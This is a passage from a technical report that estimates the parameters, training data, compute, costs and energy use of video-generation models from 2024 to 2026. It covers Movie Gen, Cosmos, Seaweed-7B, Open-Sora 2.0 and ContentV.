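All these calculations also treat Movie Gen's training as a single run at one resolution, but high-resolution clips took about three-quarters of the compute, and none of the fits covers a change from low to high resolution. For the low-resolution video stage alone (0.68×10²⁴ FLOP), the first formula gives 12 billion parameters. The agreement between 23 billion and 30 billion is therefore weak evidence that Meta chose the best size.

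The choice of model size may not have mattered much. Under the Adobe error formula, a model with 117 billion parameters trained with Movie Gen's compute would have an error of 0.1273, and one with 30 billion would have 0.1277, only 0.3% higher. The smaller model would also need about a quarter of the computation per token to generate a video. A compute-optimal size doesn't account for the computation used to generate videos, so a developer with many users has good reason to train a smaller model for longer.

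### Comparing attention patterns

In *Seaweed-7B*, ByteDance used scaling laws to choose between full attention and a pattern in which every other layer relates tokens only within the same frame. For the 5-second, 720×1280-pixel clip in the first section, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 38% fewer operations with this pattern than with full attention (calculated here).

ByteDance fitted a curve of error against compute for each attention pattern. Full attention uses more compute per token, but it gave the lower error once the compute budget was large enough. Similarly, another pattern, which restricts attention to small blocks of the video, gave lower error than full attention early in training but higher error later. A comparison on a small budget could therefore have led ByteDance to choose the wrong design for a large one.

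As a compromise for high-resolution video, ByteDance suggests pre-training with full attention, then switching to small blocks during fine-tuning. The company reports a negligible loss of quality if the switch is carefully designed.

### Training error and what viewers prefer

Despite the lower error, ByteDance's raters noticed only a marginal improvement in text-to-video generation. The improvement was clearer when the model animated a supplied image, because full attention made the motion more consistent and natural.

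The main objection to choosing a model's size from these laws is that they predict error, not how good a video looks. The error is an average over all the patches of a video and many noise levels, but viewers may care much more about a distorted hand or an object that vanishes, even if it affects only a few patches.

The best evidence for using error in place of human ratings comes from Movie Gen, where raters generally preferred later snapshots, which had lower error. Meta concluded that error could stand in for human ratings during development. But the snapshots all came from one network, so they do not show that raters would also prefer the network with lower error when networks differ in size or design.

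The Valeo models provide some evidence of how quality changes with model size, though it comes from automatic scores instead of human judges. As the models grew from 20 million to 1.1 billion parameters, their error fell and all four quality scores improved. Between 1.1 billion and 9 billion, three of the four improved, but one version of FVD, a video-quality score for which lower is better, worsened from 33.9 to 37.2. A second version, which uses a different network to compare the videos, improved from 89.5 to 75.9. Meta has found that FVD does not track human ratings of video quality, so neither result shows which model viewers would prefer.

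Ge and colleagues argue that error is the right measure for pre-training because scores based on finished videos also depend on the developer's generation settings, including the sampling method and how strongly the software pushes the result towards the caption. They would save such scores for judging the model after fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues relied on error because the field had no standard measure of video quality.

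Error is a good measure for comparing networks trained on the same data with the same objective, but many of a developer's choices change the data. Stability AI's raters preferred models trained on filtered clips, and a scaling law fitted to one dataset cannot predict that kind of gain. Fine-tuning gave Movie Gen a 35-point advantage with raters. By comparison, viewers might never notice the 0.3% difference in error between models with 30 billion and 117 billion parameters.

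## Parameters and data of open-weight models, late 2024 to 2026

The start-up Genmo released the weights of Mochi 1, a text-to-video model with 10 billion parameters, on October 22, 2024. Genmo called it the largest open video generator so far (SiliconANGLE, 2024) but published very little about how it had trained the model. Less than three weeks earlier, Meta had described Movie Gen's training in detail but did not release its weights.

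According to its model card, Genmo's *Mochi 1* uses a diffusion transformer with 48 layers to generate video. The transformer processes video tokens at a width of 3,072 and caption tokens at half that width. An autoencoder with 362 million parameters compresses video 6× in time and 8×8 in space. The card gives the overall reduction as 128×, but its other figures imply 96×, because each block of 6×8×8 pixels has 1,152 colour values and becomes 12 numbers.

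The card lists 44,520 video tokens per sequence. At 848×480 pixels with 2×2 patches, that is 28 compressed frames, or 163 original frames lasting 5.4 seconds. If 8 billion of the parameters act on video tokens, one training pass over a clip takes about 5.6×10¹⁵ FLOP by the two-term formula from the first section, and attention accounts for 62% of that (calculated here).

The Mochi 1 model card gives no figures for the number of clips, the GPUs or the length of training. Processing 10 million such clips in training would have taken 5.6×10²² FLOP, and a billion would have taken 5.6×10²⁴. The released weights are compatible with either. Genmo trained on video alone, without the usual still images, according to an interview in Tom's Guide's *Meet Mochi-1*.

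### Total and active parameters

Mochi 1 has 10 billion parameters, but some of them never process video tokens. Its layers use separate parameters for the caption and the video, with nearly four times as many for the video. The N in the compute formula should include only the active parameters, those that act on each video token. In several recent models, these are half of the total or less.

The gap between total and active parameters is widest in mixture-of-experts models. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-Video, an open-weight model from the robotics company Robbyant. In its preferred design, each layer has 128 small networks called experts, and a router picks 8 of them for each token. A few shared experts process every token. A test model of this kind had 13 billion parameters in total but only 1.4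 billion active, which developers often write as 13B-A1.4B. The name of Alibaba's larger Wan 2.2 model, A14B, follows the same convention and indicates 14 billion active parameters.

Splitting parameters among experts reduces the first term of the compute formula but not the attention term. Ma and colleagues timed a 30B-A3B model on sequences of about a million tokens. It ran only 2.59 times as fast as a dense 14-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, even though the 30B-A3B model had less than a quarter as many active parameters.

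Dense models also have parameters that do not act on every token. Tencent's HunyuanVideo has 20 layers that process caption and video separately, followed by 40 that process them together. The dimensions in *HunyuanVideo* imply that about 6.8 billion of the 13 billion parameters act on each video token (calculated here). Most of the rest process captions or adjust the network to the noise level.

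These adjustments can take up a large share of a model's parameters. The noise level is usually the same for a whole clip, so the network can compute them once per clip instead of once per token. In Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars, the adjustment layers held many parameters but did almost none of the computation. A more compact version of these layers reduced one model from 11 billion parameters to 7 billion without lowering its scores, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025).

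The Chinese company MiniMax kept large adjustment layers in H3, which it launched in July 2026. According to its model card, H3 has 33 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them in these layers. That leaves about 20 billion for the video tokens.

*Cosmos 3* (2026) describes NVIDIA's latest model family, which combines two transformers of equal size. One reads text and interprets images, and the other generates output. The largest version, Super, has 64 billion parameters, but a video token passes through only the generating transformer, which has about 31 billion, based on the published dimensions.

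The table lists the disclosed figures. The sizes of Wan and LTX-Video (made by the Israeli company Lightricks) come from *YoCausal* (2026), a benchmark of open video models. The active parameter counts for Mochi 1, HunyuanVideo and both Cosmos families are this report's calculations, and the count for Mochi 1 is an upper limit. A blank cell does not mean the developer withheld the figure.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active per video token | Video | Images | Hardware |
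|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mochi 1 | Oct 2024 | 10B | Up to 8B | | None | |
| HunyuanVideo | Dec 2024 | 13B | 6.8B | About 1M clips for fine-tuning | Billions | |
| Cosmos, diffusion models | Jan 2025 | 7B; 14B | 6.6B; 13.2B | About 100M clips, plus 10M for fine-tuning | | 10,000 H100s over three months, for the whole family |
| LTX-Video | 2024–2025 | 2B; 13B | | | | |
| Wan 2.1 | 2025 | 1.3B; 14B | | | | |
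| Wan 2.2, smaller model | 2025 | 5B | | | | |
| Wan 2.2, A14B | 2025 | | 14B | | | |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Jun 2026 | 16B | 7B | 347.7M clips | 767M | 1,024 GB200s |
| Cosmos 3 Super | Jun 2026 | 64B | 31B | 347.7M clips | 767M | 2,048 GB200s |
| LingBot-Video, test models | Jul 2026 | 13B to 120B | 1.4B to 11B | | | |
| MiniMax H3 | Jul 2026 | 33B | About 20B | | | |

The table is a sample. Other open-weight releases of the period include Step-Video-T2V, MAGI-1, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and LTX-2.

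### From raw footage to training clips

The first Cosmos family has one of the best-documented data pipelines among these models. NVIDIA started with about 20 million hours of proprietary and public internet video, at resolutions from 720p to 4K, and extracted about 100 million clips for pre-training.

| Step | Method | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Proprietary and public internet video | About 20 million hours |
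| Cutting | Split at every change of shot | Clips under 2 seconds dropped, those over 60 seconds divided |
| Filtering | Remove distorted, unattractive, static, shaky or text-covered clips and unwanted types | Worst 15% by distortion removed |
| Captioning | Language model describes 8 frames | 97 words on average |
| Removing duplicates | Compare clips within groups of similar ones | About 30% removed |
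| Result | | About 100 million clips for pre-training and 10 million for fine-tuning |

Videos are first cut into separate shots, because clips that jump between scenes would teach the model that such jumps are normal. A common tool, PySceneDetect, detects cuts by sudden changes in colour. NVIDIA compared it with TransNetV2, a neural network trained to recognise cuts. On the hardest of four test sets, 40% of the cuts that PySceneDetect reported were real, compared with 69% for TransNetV2, which also found more of the real cuts. NVIDIA chose TransNetV2 and then converted every clip to a single video format.

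Developers choose filters partly based on what a model is for. NVIDIA set a low threshold for visual appeal, which matters less for training robots, and removed animation and video-game footage because their physics can be unrealistic. It also sampled more clips of people handling objects and fewer landscapes. A developer of a general video generator might reverse several of these choices.

NVIDIA captioned the clips with its own 13-billion-parameter model. At the published speed of 1.96 clips per second on one H100, captioning the roughly 143 million clips left before deduplication would take about 20,000 GPU-hours (calculated here). The true figure is higher because long clips received several captions. Without NVIDIA's optimisations, captioning would take more than nine times as long.

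To find duplicates, software converts each clip into a list of numbers that represents its content. Comparing every pair among 143 million clips would take about 10¹⁶ comparisons. NVIDIA sorted the clips into 10,000 groups and compared them only within each group, which reduces the number of comparisons to about 10¹² if the groups are equal in size. It kept the highest-resolution clip from each set of duplicates.

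The final clips last from 2 to 60 seconds, so 100 million of them contain between 56,000 and 1.7 million hours. At most about 8% of the original footage therefore remained, or 1.4% if the clips averaged 10 seconds (calculated here). The two published removal rates would together leave 60% of the footage, or 12 million hours, if they applied equally to long and short clips. Cutting and the other filters would then have removed at least 86% of that.

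Processing this much video is a large computing job. NVIDIA estimates that its optimised software, running on 1,000 GPUs, can process 20 million hours of video in days. An unoptimised pipeline on ordinary processors using the same power would take 89 times as long.

### Why clip counts stay level

Stability AI kept 152 million clips in 2023, while Meta, NVIDIA and ByteDance each reported around 100 million in 2024 and 2025. Training data may still have grown or improved in that time.

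The number of clips that pass a filter depends on its threshold, so a developer who doubles the raw footage can use a stricter filter and end up with the same number of clips, but of higher quality. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), on the successor to the first Cosmos models, describes a substantially expanded collection and filtering pipeline, including a second check that uses a vision-language model to detect remaining defects.

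A single model can also have several datasets, any of which a developer could quote as its training data. Tencent prepared four for HunyuanVideo, at rising resolutions, and removed between a fifth and a half of the clips at each step. The 720p set was therefore between 13% and 51% the size of the 256p set (calculated here). People then chose about a million clips for fine-tuning, judging features such as lighting, colour and whether an action was complete.

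Sampling can change what a model learns without changing the dataset. Ma and colleagues sorted LingBot-Video's training data into a graph of 50,000 visual concepts and several hundred kinds of action. After the first two training stages, they measured the model's error on each, then showed it more examples of rare or difficult ones and fewer of those it already handled well. They also used the graph to identify missing actions so they could collect more footage of them.

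For Cosmos 3, NVIDIA replaced free-form captions with a fixed template that covers subjects, background, lighting, camera and motion. In its tests, the free-form captions were usually accurate but left out details of complicated scenes. Captions written with the template included many more of those details and were still accurate.

Cosmos 3 also breaks the pattern of level clip counts. Its pre-training set has 347.7 million clips, about 3.5 times as many as the first Cosmos family's. NVIDIA drew these from 3 billion source videos, or one clip for every 8.6 videos, and kept about one in ten of 7.8 billion images. It is unclear whether the raw footage grew, because NVIDIA reported hours of footage for the first family but the number of videos for Cosmos 3. If the 3 billion videos averaged 28 seconds, like Movie Gen's, they would total 23 million hours, slightly more than the first family's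 total in 2025. At five minutes each, they would total 250 million hours.

### What 10,000 GPUs for three months allows

NVIDIA says it trained all the models in the first Cosmos paper on a cluster of 10,000 H100s in three months. Assuming 90 days, that is 21.6 million GPU-hours, about nine times the estimate for Movie Gen's pre-training. The calculations in this section are this report's own.

At the H100's dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, the cluster could not have exceeded 7.7×10²⁵ FLOP in that time. A more realistic limit assumes 40% utilisation. NVIDIA's own benchmark supports this choice, since a 7-billion-parameter diffusion transformer ran at 414 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 74,000-token sequences, or 42% of the peak. The result is:

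10,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 989×10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP

This limit is for the whole family, and NVIDIA did not divide the GPU time among the models. The family has two text-to-video diffusion models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and a version of each that continues an existing video. It also has four models with 4 to 13 billion parameters that predict video piece by piece, and further versions for robots, driving and camera control.

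Assuming that one model used the whole cluster gives implausible results. In the same benchmark, each GPU processed 2,933 tokens per second. At that speed, 10,000 GPUs would process about 230 trillion tokens in three months. Cosmos's compression turns a 121-frame clip at 720×1280 into 57,600 tokens, so the model would train on 4 billion such clips, or 40 passes over the pre-training set.

The compute was probably not split evenly among the eight main models. The versions that continue a video started from models that NVIDIA had already trained, and the larger models need more computation per token. An even split would give each model 2.7 million GPU-hours and 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Movie Gen. The three months may also include tests, failed runs and idle time. The published figure therefore gives an upper limit on each model's compute but no useful lower limit.

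### Did models keep growing after Movie Gen?

Until June 2026, no model in the table had more total parameters than Movie Gen, which has 30 billion. Two released models then exceeded that count, Cosmos 3 Super with 64 billion and MiniMax H3 with 33 billion. The largest LingBot-Video test models had 60 billion and 120 billion parameters, but they were unfinished experiments.

The increase is smaller when measured by active parameters. About 26 billion of Movie Gen's parameters act on each video token, compared with 31 billion for Cosmos 3 Super and 20 billion for H3. The largest disclosed generator of 2026 is therefore about a fifth larger than the one Meta presented 20 months earlier. Among the models in the table, main generator size has nearly levelled off, although the largest total parameter count for a finished model has doubled.

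Training compute may have risen somewhat more. NVIDIA pre-trained Cosmos 3 Super on 17.86 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Movie Gen processed. The model has 31.2 billion active parameters, so the parameter term is 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. The attention term depends on clip length, for which NVIDIA gives only a maximum at each resolution. If every clip had the maximum length, and tokens were divided among resolutions in the same proportions as training batches, attention would roughly double the total, to 6.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Cosmos 3 Super's pre-training thus took one to two times as much compute as Movie Gen's.

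One explanation for the levelling off is that developers found ways to improve their models with less compute. Stronger compression is probably the most important. Each token in Cosmos 3 covers 4 frames and 32×32 pixels, so the 5-second, 720×1280-pixel clip from the first section would have about 27,000 tokens instead of 108,000. For the 7-billion-parameter model in that section, this would cut the operations per clip by about 90%. MiniMax reports a similar fourfold gain in effective sequence length from H3's new autoencoder and credits it with making 2K video practical.

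Mixture-of-experts models also improve results without a matching increase in compute. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the 13B-A1.4B model had clearly lower error than a dense 1.3-billion-parameter model at similar compute per token, and the 30B-A3B model came close to a dense 14-billion-parameter model. Going from 64 experts to 128 helped much more than going from 128 to 256.

The two released versions of Cosmos 3 offer some evidence that using a larger generator now improves results only slightly. Super has more than four times as many active parameters as Nano, but in NVIDIA's summary of results it scored 80.0 to Nano's 79.4 for text-to-video, and 82.8 to 82.7 for animating an image. However, NVIDIA trained Nano on 31 trillion tokens, 74% more than it used for Super, which would have narrowed the gap. The benchmark may also be too coarse to separate good models.

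The other explanation is that developers would build larger models if they could afford to. MiniMax acknowledges that H3's size leaves room for improvement and calls scaling "a clear path forward". H3 was already competitive. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked it first for video editing and second for text-to-video, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. The largest released model in the table is also consistent with this explanation, since it comes from NVIDIA, which makes AI chips.

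Ma and colleagues faced the same constraint and did not have the resources to finish their training runs. They tested models with up to 120 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active, and found that larger models consistently had lower training error after the same number of steps. Comparing by steps favors the larger models, because each step of the largest used about eight times as much of the computation that scales with parameter count as a step of the smallest. The results show that size still helped early in training, but not that it was the best use of the compute.

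Users' hardware may limit model size as much as developers' resources do. Mochi 1 needs about 60 GB of memory to run on a single GPU with Genmo's own software, although other software can run it on less than 20 GB. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone of a 30-billion-parameter model would fill 60 GB. A developer that wants people to run its model at home therefore has a reason to keep it small, whatever size a scaling law gives as optimal. A mixture-of-experts design does not remove the memory requirement, because the inactive experts still have to be stored.

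These explanations can both be true, and the published experiments cannot separate them. To do that, researchers would have to train dense models of, for example, 15, 30 and 60 billion parameters to completion on the same data with the same compute, then ask people to compare the videos.

The levelling off may also partly reflect which developers still publish model sizes. Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2, but *VTR-Bench* (2026) lists Wan 3.0 as proprietary, alongside Kling 3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. If developers stop disclosing sizes when their models become large or commercially valuable, the disclosed sizes will level off even if the largest models keep growing.

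## Published GPU-hours and training costs, 2025

Meta and NVIDIA reported how many GPUs they used but not how many hours each model took to train. Three reports on 2025 models gave more complete figures: GPU-hours for ByteDance's Seaweed-7B, a dollar cost for HPC-AI Tech's Open-Sora 2.0, and the number of processors and weeks for ContentV, from a second ByteDance team. All three presented their models as low-cost competitors to larger ones.

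### From GPU-hours to operations

*Seaweed-7B* reports 665,000 H100-hours, equivalent to 27.7 days on 1,000 GPUs, at 38% utilisation. The hardware formula from the first section gives:

665,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989×10¹² × 0.38 ≈ 9.0×10²³ FLOP

This estimate is a little over a quarter of the one for Movie Gen and requires fewer assumptions, because ByteDance published both the GPU-hours and the utilisation. If utilisation averaged only 30% over the whole run, the total would be 7.1×10²³ FLOP.

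ByteDance divided the training steps among four stages but did not publish the batch sizes, so the division of compute is uncertain. The last two columns show two possible divisions, calculated here for 8-second clips at 24 frames per second. Both exclude the still images mixed into the video stages.

| Video resolution | Share of steps | Share of compute if every step had the same number of tokens | Share of compute if every step had the same number of examples |
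|---|---|---|---|
| None, images only | 37.5% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 256×256 | 25% | 15% | 2% |
| 640×480 | 25% | 32% | 22% |
| 1280×720 | 12.5% | 37% | 76% |

Developers usually put fewer clips in a batch as the clips get longer, so the first possibility is probably closer to the truth. Either way, the model cannot have been trained on most of its data at full resolution. One pass over 100 million 8-second clips at 1280×720 would take about 5×10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times the compute of the whole run. The last stage had enough compute for roughly 7 to 14 million such clips.

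ByteDance's filters reduced the share of unusable clips from 42% to 2.9%, according to a manual check. Meta had rejected videos with borders or prominent text, but ByteDance's software cropped out borders, logos and captions where possible and discarded a clip only if no usable area remained. ByteDance also added a few million computer-rendered videos to improve camera movement and the depiction of human bodies. For fine-tuning, it used 700,000 videos selected by people and gave extra weight to the best 50,000.

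### A full run for $200,000

*Open-Sora 2.0* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the cost of a model that HPC-AI Tech released in March 2025. The team trained it on NVIDIA H200s, which have the same peak rate as the H100 but more memory, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Clips in dataset | GPUs | GPU-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, 256 pixels | 70 million | 224 | 2,240 | $107,500 |
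| Text- and image-to-video, 256 pixels | 10 million | 192 | 384 | $18,400 |
| Text- and image-to-video, 768 pixels | 5 million | 192 | 1,536 | $73,700 |
| Total | | | 4,160 | $199,600 |

The total is 99,840 GPU-hours, less than a sixth of Seaweed-7B's. Most of the saving at this stage came from training at low resolution. A 129-frame clip took 40 times as long to process at 768 pixels as at 256, so the team used low-resolution clips to teach the model motion and trained only briefly on high-resolution ones. They also found that the model adapted to high resolution more easily when it received the first frame as an image, since training could then focus on motion.

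The training compute is less certain than the cost. Peng and colleagues report utilisation of up to 38.19% in the first two stages and 35.75% in the third, which implies a total of 1.3×10²³ FLOP. But they also publish the batch sizes, number of steps and network shape, and counting operations from these gives only about 5×10²² FLOP (calculated here, assuming the longest clips in each stage). The batch sizes and measured speeds imply that the third stage took 7.5 days, close to the reported 8, so the operation count is unlikely to be far off. The reported utilisation may be a best case, or may count parameters that do not act on every token (about 6.5 billion act on each video token). A range of 0.5 to 1.3×10²³ FLOP covers both estimates.

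The same figures show that the third stage processed at most about 4 million clips, and probably closer to 1.3 million, so it did not complete one pass through its 5-million-clip dataset.

At $2 per GPU-hour, Seaweed-7B would have cost $1.33 million to train, and Movie Gen's pre-training would have cost about $4.7 million. On these estimates, Movie Gen cost 23 times as much as Open-Sora, whereas the Open-Sora paper puts its model's cost at a fifth to a tenth of that of "comparable models like MovieGen".

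The rental price is low by later standards. *Asuka-FM* (2026), a paper on training an image model with consumer hardware, uses $2.89 per H100-hour, which would raise Open-Sora 2.0's cost to $289,000. GPU-hours are better for comparisons across years because they do not change with rental prices.

### Why ContentV's four weeks convert poorly

*ContentV* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model for four weeks on 256 neural processing units (NPUs), AI chips used instead of GPUs. That is about 172,000 NPU-hours. The paper does not name the chip, but it lists Huawei software, so the NPUs were probably from Huawei's Ascend line.

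Each NPU has 64 GB of memory and, according to the paper, a peak rate of 320 teraFLOP/s, about a third of an H100's. Scaled by peak rate, the run is equivalent to 56,000 H100-hours. This assumes the NPUs reached the same utilisation as H100s would have, but the paper does not report utilisation.

Adding up the operations for every stage of the published training schedule, with the 2.7 billion parameters that act on each video token, gives about 4×10²² FLOP (calculated here). The processors would then have averaged 20% of their peak. At Seaweed-7B's 38% of peak, the same work could be done in 29,000 H100-hours, half the first figure and a sixth of the raw processor-hours.

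The paper mentions sequences of more than 116,000 tokens, which does not fit this calculation. That length is right for 5-second clips at 1280×720, but the largest clips in the schedule are 768×432 and have about 41,000 tokens. Training on the longer sequences would have required the NPUs to run above 80% of their peak for the whole four weeks, so the schedule is much more believable than the 116,000-token figure.

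Lin and colleagues say that they gave most of their computational resources to the second of three video training stages, which used long, low-resolution clips. That stage had the most steps but took about a quarter of the total operations, while the high-resolution stage after it took more than half.

### What the totals leave out

The reports draw the boundary of a training run in different places.

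| Item | Seaweed-7B | Open-Sora 2.0 | ContentV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | Trained from scratch | FLUX, not counted | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, not counted |
| Autoencoder | Own, not clear if counted | HunyuanVideo's, not counted | Wan 2.1's, not counted |
| Captioning | Own 7B model, not clear if counted | Two existing models, not counted | Existing 7B and 72B models, not counted |
| Fine-tuning | On 256 GPUs, not clear if counted | Third stage, counted | Not clear if counted |

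The largest omission from the published figures is probably the training of the image models that some video models started from. Open-Sora 2.0 started from FLUX, a text-to-image model by Black Forest Labs. Peng and colleagues give FLUX's size as 11 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's *FLUX.1-dev* page lists 12 billion. The network's dimensions imply 11.8 billion, so the first figure appears to be rounded down and the second rounded up.

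Black Forest Labs has released no official account of FLUX's training (Greenberg, 2025, *Demystifying Flux Architecture*). For a sense of scale, the Open-Sora team's speed measurements show that eight H200s could train the network on 47.6 images a second at 256 pixels, or 7.4 a second at 1,024 pixels. At those speeds, training on 2.1 billion 256-pixel images or 330 million 1,024-pixel images would use as many GPU-hours as all of Open-Sora 2.0's training.

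Movie Gen's image stage used 1.94 billion small images, and a dedicated image generator also needs large ones. If FLUX trained on 2 billion small images and 1 billion large ones, its training would have taken about 390,000 H200-hours, or 2×10²³ FLOP (calculated here). These image counts are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of five. If they are right, the computation behind the "$200k" model, including FLUX's training, would cost nearly $1 million. The team also used a distilled version of FLUX, which was trained to imitate another model, and training that other model would add to the total.

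ContentV shows that a video model can reuse much of an image model. When Lin and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion's image autoencoder with one for video, the generator at first produced meaningless pictures, with an FID of 294 (lower is better). The FID fell to 28 after 200 training steps and to 13.05 after 1,600, close to the 12.8 measured before the switch. Those 1,600 steps used less than 0.1% of the run's compute (calculated here). Video LDM avoided such a switch in 2023, but ContentV's results suggest that it can take very little compute.

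Captioning takes less compute than training. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of unsafe image generation, a 7-billion-parameter model labelled 7.94 million images in about 370 H100-hours. At that rate, labelling one image from each of Seaweed-7B's 100 million clips would take about 4,700 hours. NVIDIA's captioner, which processed 8 frames per clip, would need 14,000 hours for the same number of clips. ByteDance's captioner processed 32 frames per clip and generated two captions. If the time rose in proportion to the number of frames, captioning may have taken around 57,000 hours, or 9% of the published total.

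None of the three reports gives the cost of failed runs and experiments. Open-Sora's $199,600 covers "a single full training run". It excludes the same team's work on a new autoencoder that compressed video more strongly, including adapting the generator to it on up to 160 GPUs. The adapted model was faster but blurrier, and the team ran out of compute before training converged. ByteDance's other versions of Seaweed-7B used similar GPU resources, so one more complete run would double the 665,000 hours.

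The published cost also excludes staff. The Open-Sora paper lists 19 project leaders and core contributors who worked on the model throughout its development. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, their combined pay would exceed the GPU cost in less than six weeks.

### Did the cheaper models match the larger ones?

ByteDance has the best evidence, which comes from MagicArena, a website where people see two videos made from the same prompt and choose the better one or call a tie. The site converts the votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. More than 500 people took part, and each model appeared in at least 7,000 comparisons.

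Seaweed-7B scored 1,047 Elo points for animating a supplied image, second to Kling 1.6. Wan 2.1, with 14 billion parameters, scored 1,015, and HunyuanVideo, with 13 billion, scored 944. These gaps imply that Seaweed-7B would win about 55% of decisive votes against Wan 2.1 and 64% against HunyuanVideo (calculated here). For text-to-video, it ranked second, behind Google's Veo 2 and ahead of Wan 2.1 and Kling 1.6.

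The comparison in *Seaweed-7B* is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model could compete with models twice its size in early 2025. ByteDance has weaker evidence for its claim that the larger models used much more GPU time. The paper cites Movie Gen's 6,000 GPUs, but Movie Gen was not in the comparison, and the paper gives no GPU-hours for Wan 2.1 or HunyuanVideo.

In a smaller test by Peng and colleagues, ten professional evaluators compared videos for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. The team generated only one video per prompt with each model to avoid picking the best. Open-Sora 2.0 beat each of its main rivals, including HunyuanVideo and Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, on at least two of three criteria: visual quality, faithfulness to the prompt and motion. With only 100 prompts, two equally good models could easily score 55 to 45 by chance.

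The look of the videos in the test also depends partly on the image model FLUX, because Open-Sora 2.0 by default generates the first frame with FLUX and then animates it. A fair comparison of training costs would have to include FLUX both as the starting point for training and as part of the finished system.

Five people compared ContentV's videos with those of three open-weight models. Lin and colleagues report the results as ratios, in which ties count for both sides and a value above 1 favours ContentV. ContentV scored 1.30 against Wan 2.1, 1.57 against CogVideoX-5B and 1.68 against HunyuanVideo. Without ties, 1.30 would mean winning 57% of the votes. The paper does not give the number of videos. HunyuanVideo unexpectedly did worse than CogVideoX-5B, an older model less than half its size, which suggests that the ratios reflect these five people's tastes or a small set of prompts.

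Two of the teams also used VBench, which scores videos automatically on 16 aspects. ContentV scored 85.14 with long prompts and 84.11 with short ones, compared with 86.22 for Wan 2.1, 84.34 for Open-Sora 2.0 and 83.24 for HunyuanVideo. The 1.03-point difference between ContentV's two scores is about as large as the gap between several competing models. Wan 2.1 scored higher than ContentV on VBench, but the five human judges preferred ContentV.

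### From single runs to a whole industry

Published totals are so rare that a single one can influence an estimate for the entire sector. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) modelled the worldwide environmental footprint of text-to-video services, including training, generation and storage. They assumed that a training run uses between 130 and 1,800 MWh, most likely 465 MWh.

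The most likely value is 465 MWh, which is Seaweed-7B's 665,000 H100-hours multiplied by the H100's rated power of 700 watts. The low end represents an efficient 14-billion-parameter model like Wan, and the high end represents a frontier model with 30 billion parameters. Movie Gen's estimated 2.3 million H100-hours would come to about 1,600 MWh, close to the top of the range.

To estimate how many GPUs the training occupied, Coignion and colleagues converted the energy back into hours, but they assumed that the chips ran at 80% of rated power, where they had used full power to calculate the energy. Seaweed-7B's 465 MWh therefore gives about 830,000 GPU-hours, a quarter more than ByteDance reported. They acknowledge the difference and note that it doesn't change the energy figure. It does inflate the estimated number of GPUs and their idle power draw. Using 80% for both conversions would have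 kept ByteDance's hours and lowered the energy to 372 MWh.

They next estimated the number of training runs at 20 to 40 a year. They counted 27 laboratories that had trained and released a commercial video model between 2024 and late 2026, lowered this to 20 to be cautious, and assumed that each trains one or two models a year.

Finally, the estimate adds the energy used in development, including preliminary and failed runs. It assumes that development took 0.5 to 6 times as much energy as the final run, most likely 3 times, so the total is 1.5 to 7 times the energy of the final run. This range draws on studies of two other kinds of model. Development took about half as much as the final run for OLMo, a family of language models, and up to 40 times as much for Moshi, a speech model with a radically new design.

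With 30 runs and the most likely value for every other input, the GPUs use about 56,000 MWh a year for training (30 × 465 MWh × 4), equal to 120 Seaweed-7B runs (calculated here). The simulations average more, about 100,000 MWh, because the range for a single run extends much further above 465 MWh than below it. Including servers, networking and cooling brings the total to about 2.6 times the GPU energy.

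Training accounts for 31% of the sector's greenhouse gas emissions in 2026 and 33% of its electricity use, which has a median total of 724 GWh. Generating videos accounts for nearly all the rest. Halving the number of training runs would lower emissions by 17%.

Coignion and colleagues call training "the least measured part of the model". None of the providers they studied discloses the training compute of its closed models, so they extrapolate from a few published training runs of smaller models. They believe their assumptions make the training estimate too low, since commercial models are probably larger and the estimate assumes that model size stays constant over time. They also cite spending data from three AI companies, at which computing for research and development accounts for 40 to 52% of operating expenses.

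That is plausible, but their assumption that GPUs always run at full rated power raises the estimate. The range for a single run also leaves out the published examples that used the least energy. At 700 watts per GPU, Open-Sora 2.0 used about 70 MWh, roughly half the range's minimum. If many of the 20 laboratories build on existing image models, as HPC-AI Tech did, the typical run could use well below 465 MWh.

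Varying only the energy per training run changes the sector's estimated electricity use by 383 GWh between the 5th and 95th percentiles, while varying only the number of videos generated changes it by 160 GWh. A few more published GPU-hour totals, especially for large commercial models, would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of videos.

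## What can be inferred about undisclosed models, 2025 and 2026

Google, OpenAI, Kuaishou and ByteDance are not known to have published a parameter count, dataset size or compute total for Veo 2, Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling or Seedance. Outsiders have to infer these figures from model cards, public rankings and estimates of each company's hardware.

### What the developers disclose

Google's *Veo 2 Model Card* (2025) lists video and images as the training data and TPUs, Google's own AI chips, as the hardware. Google captioned the videos with its Gemini models and removed near-duplicates. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) also lists audio as training data. Neither card gives the number of chips, the training time or the amount of data. Google's technical report on Veo 3, *Veo*, mentions a transformer and "a large dataset" but doesn't give the size of either.

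OpenAI disclosed even less about Sora 2. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) names no hardware and describes the data only by origin.

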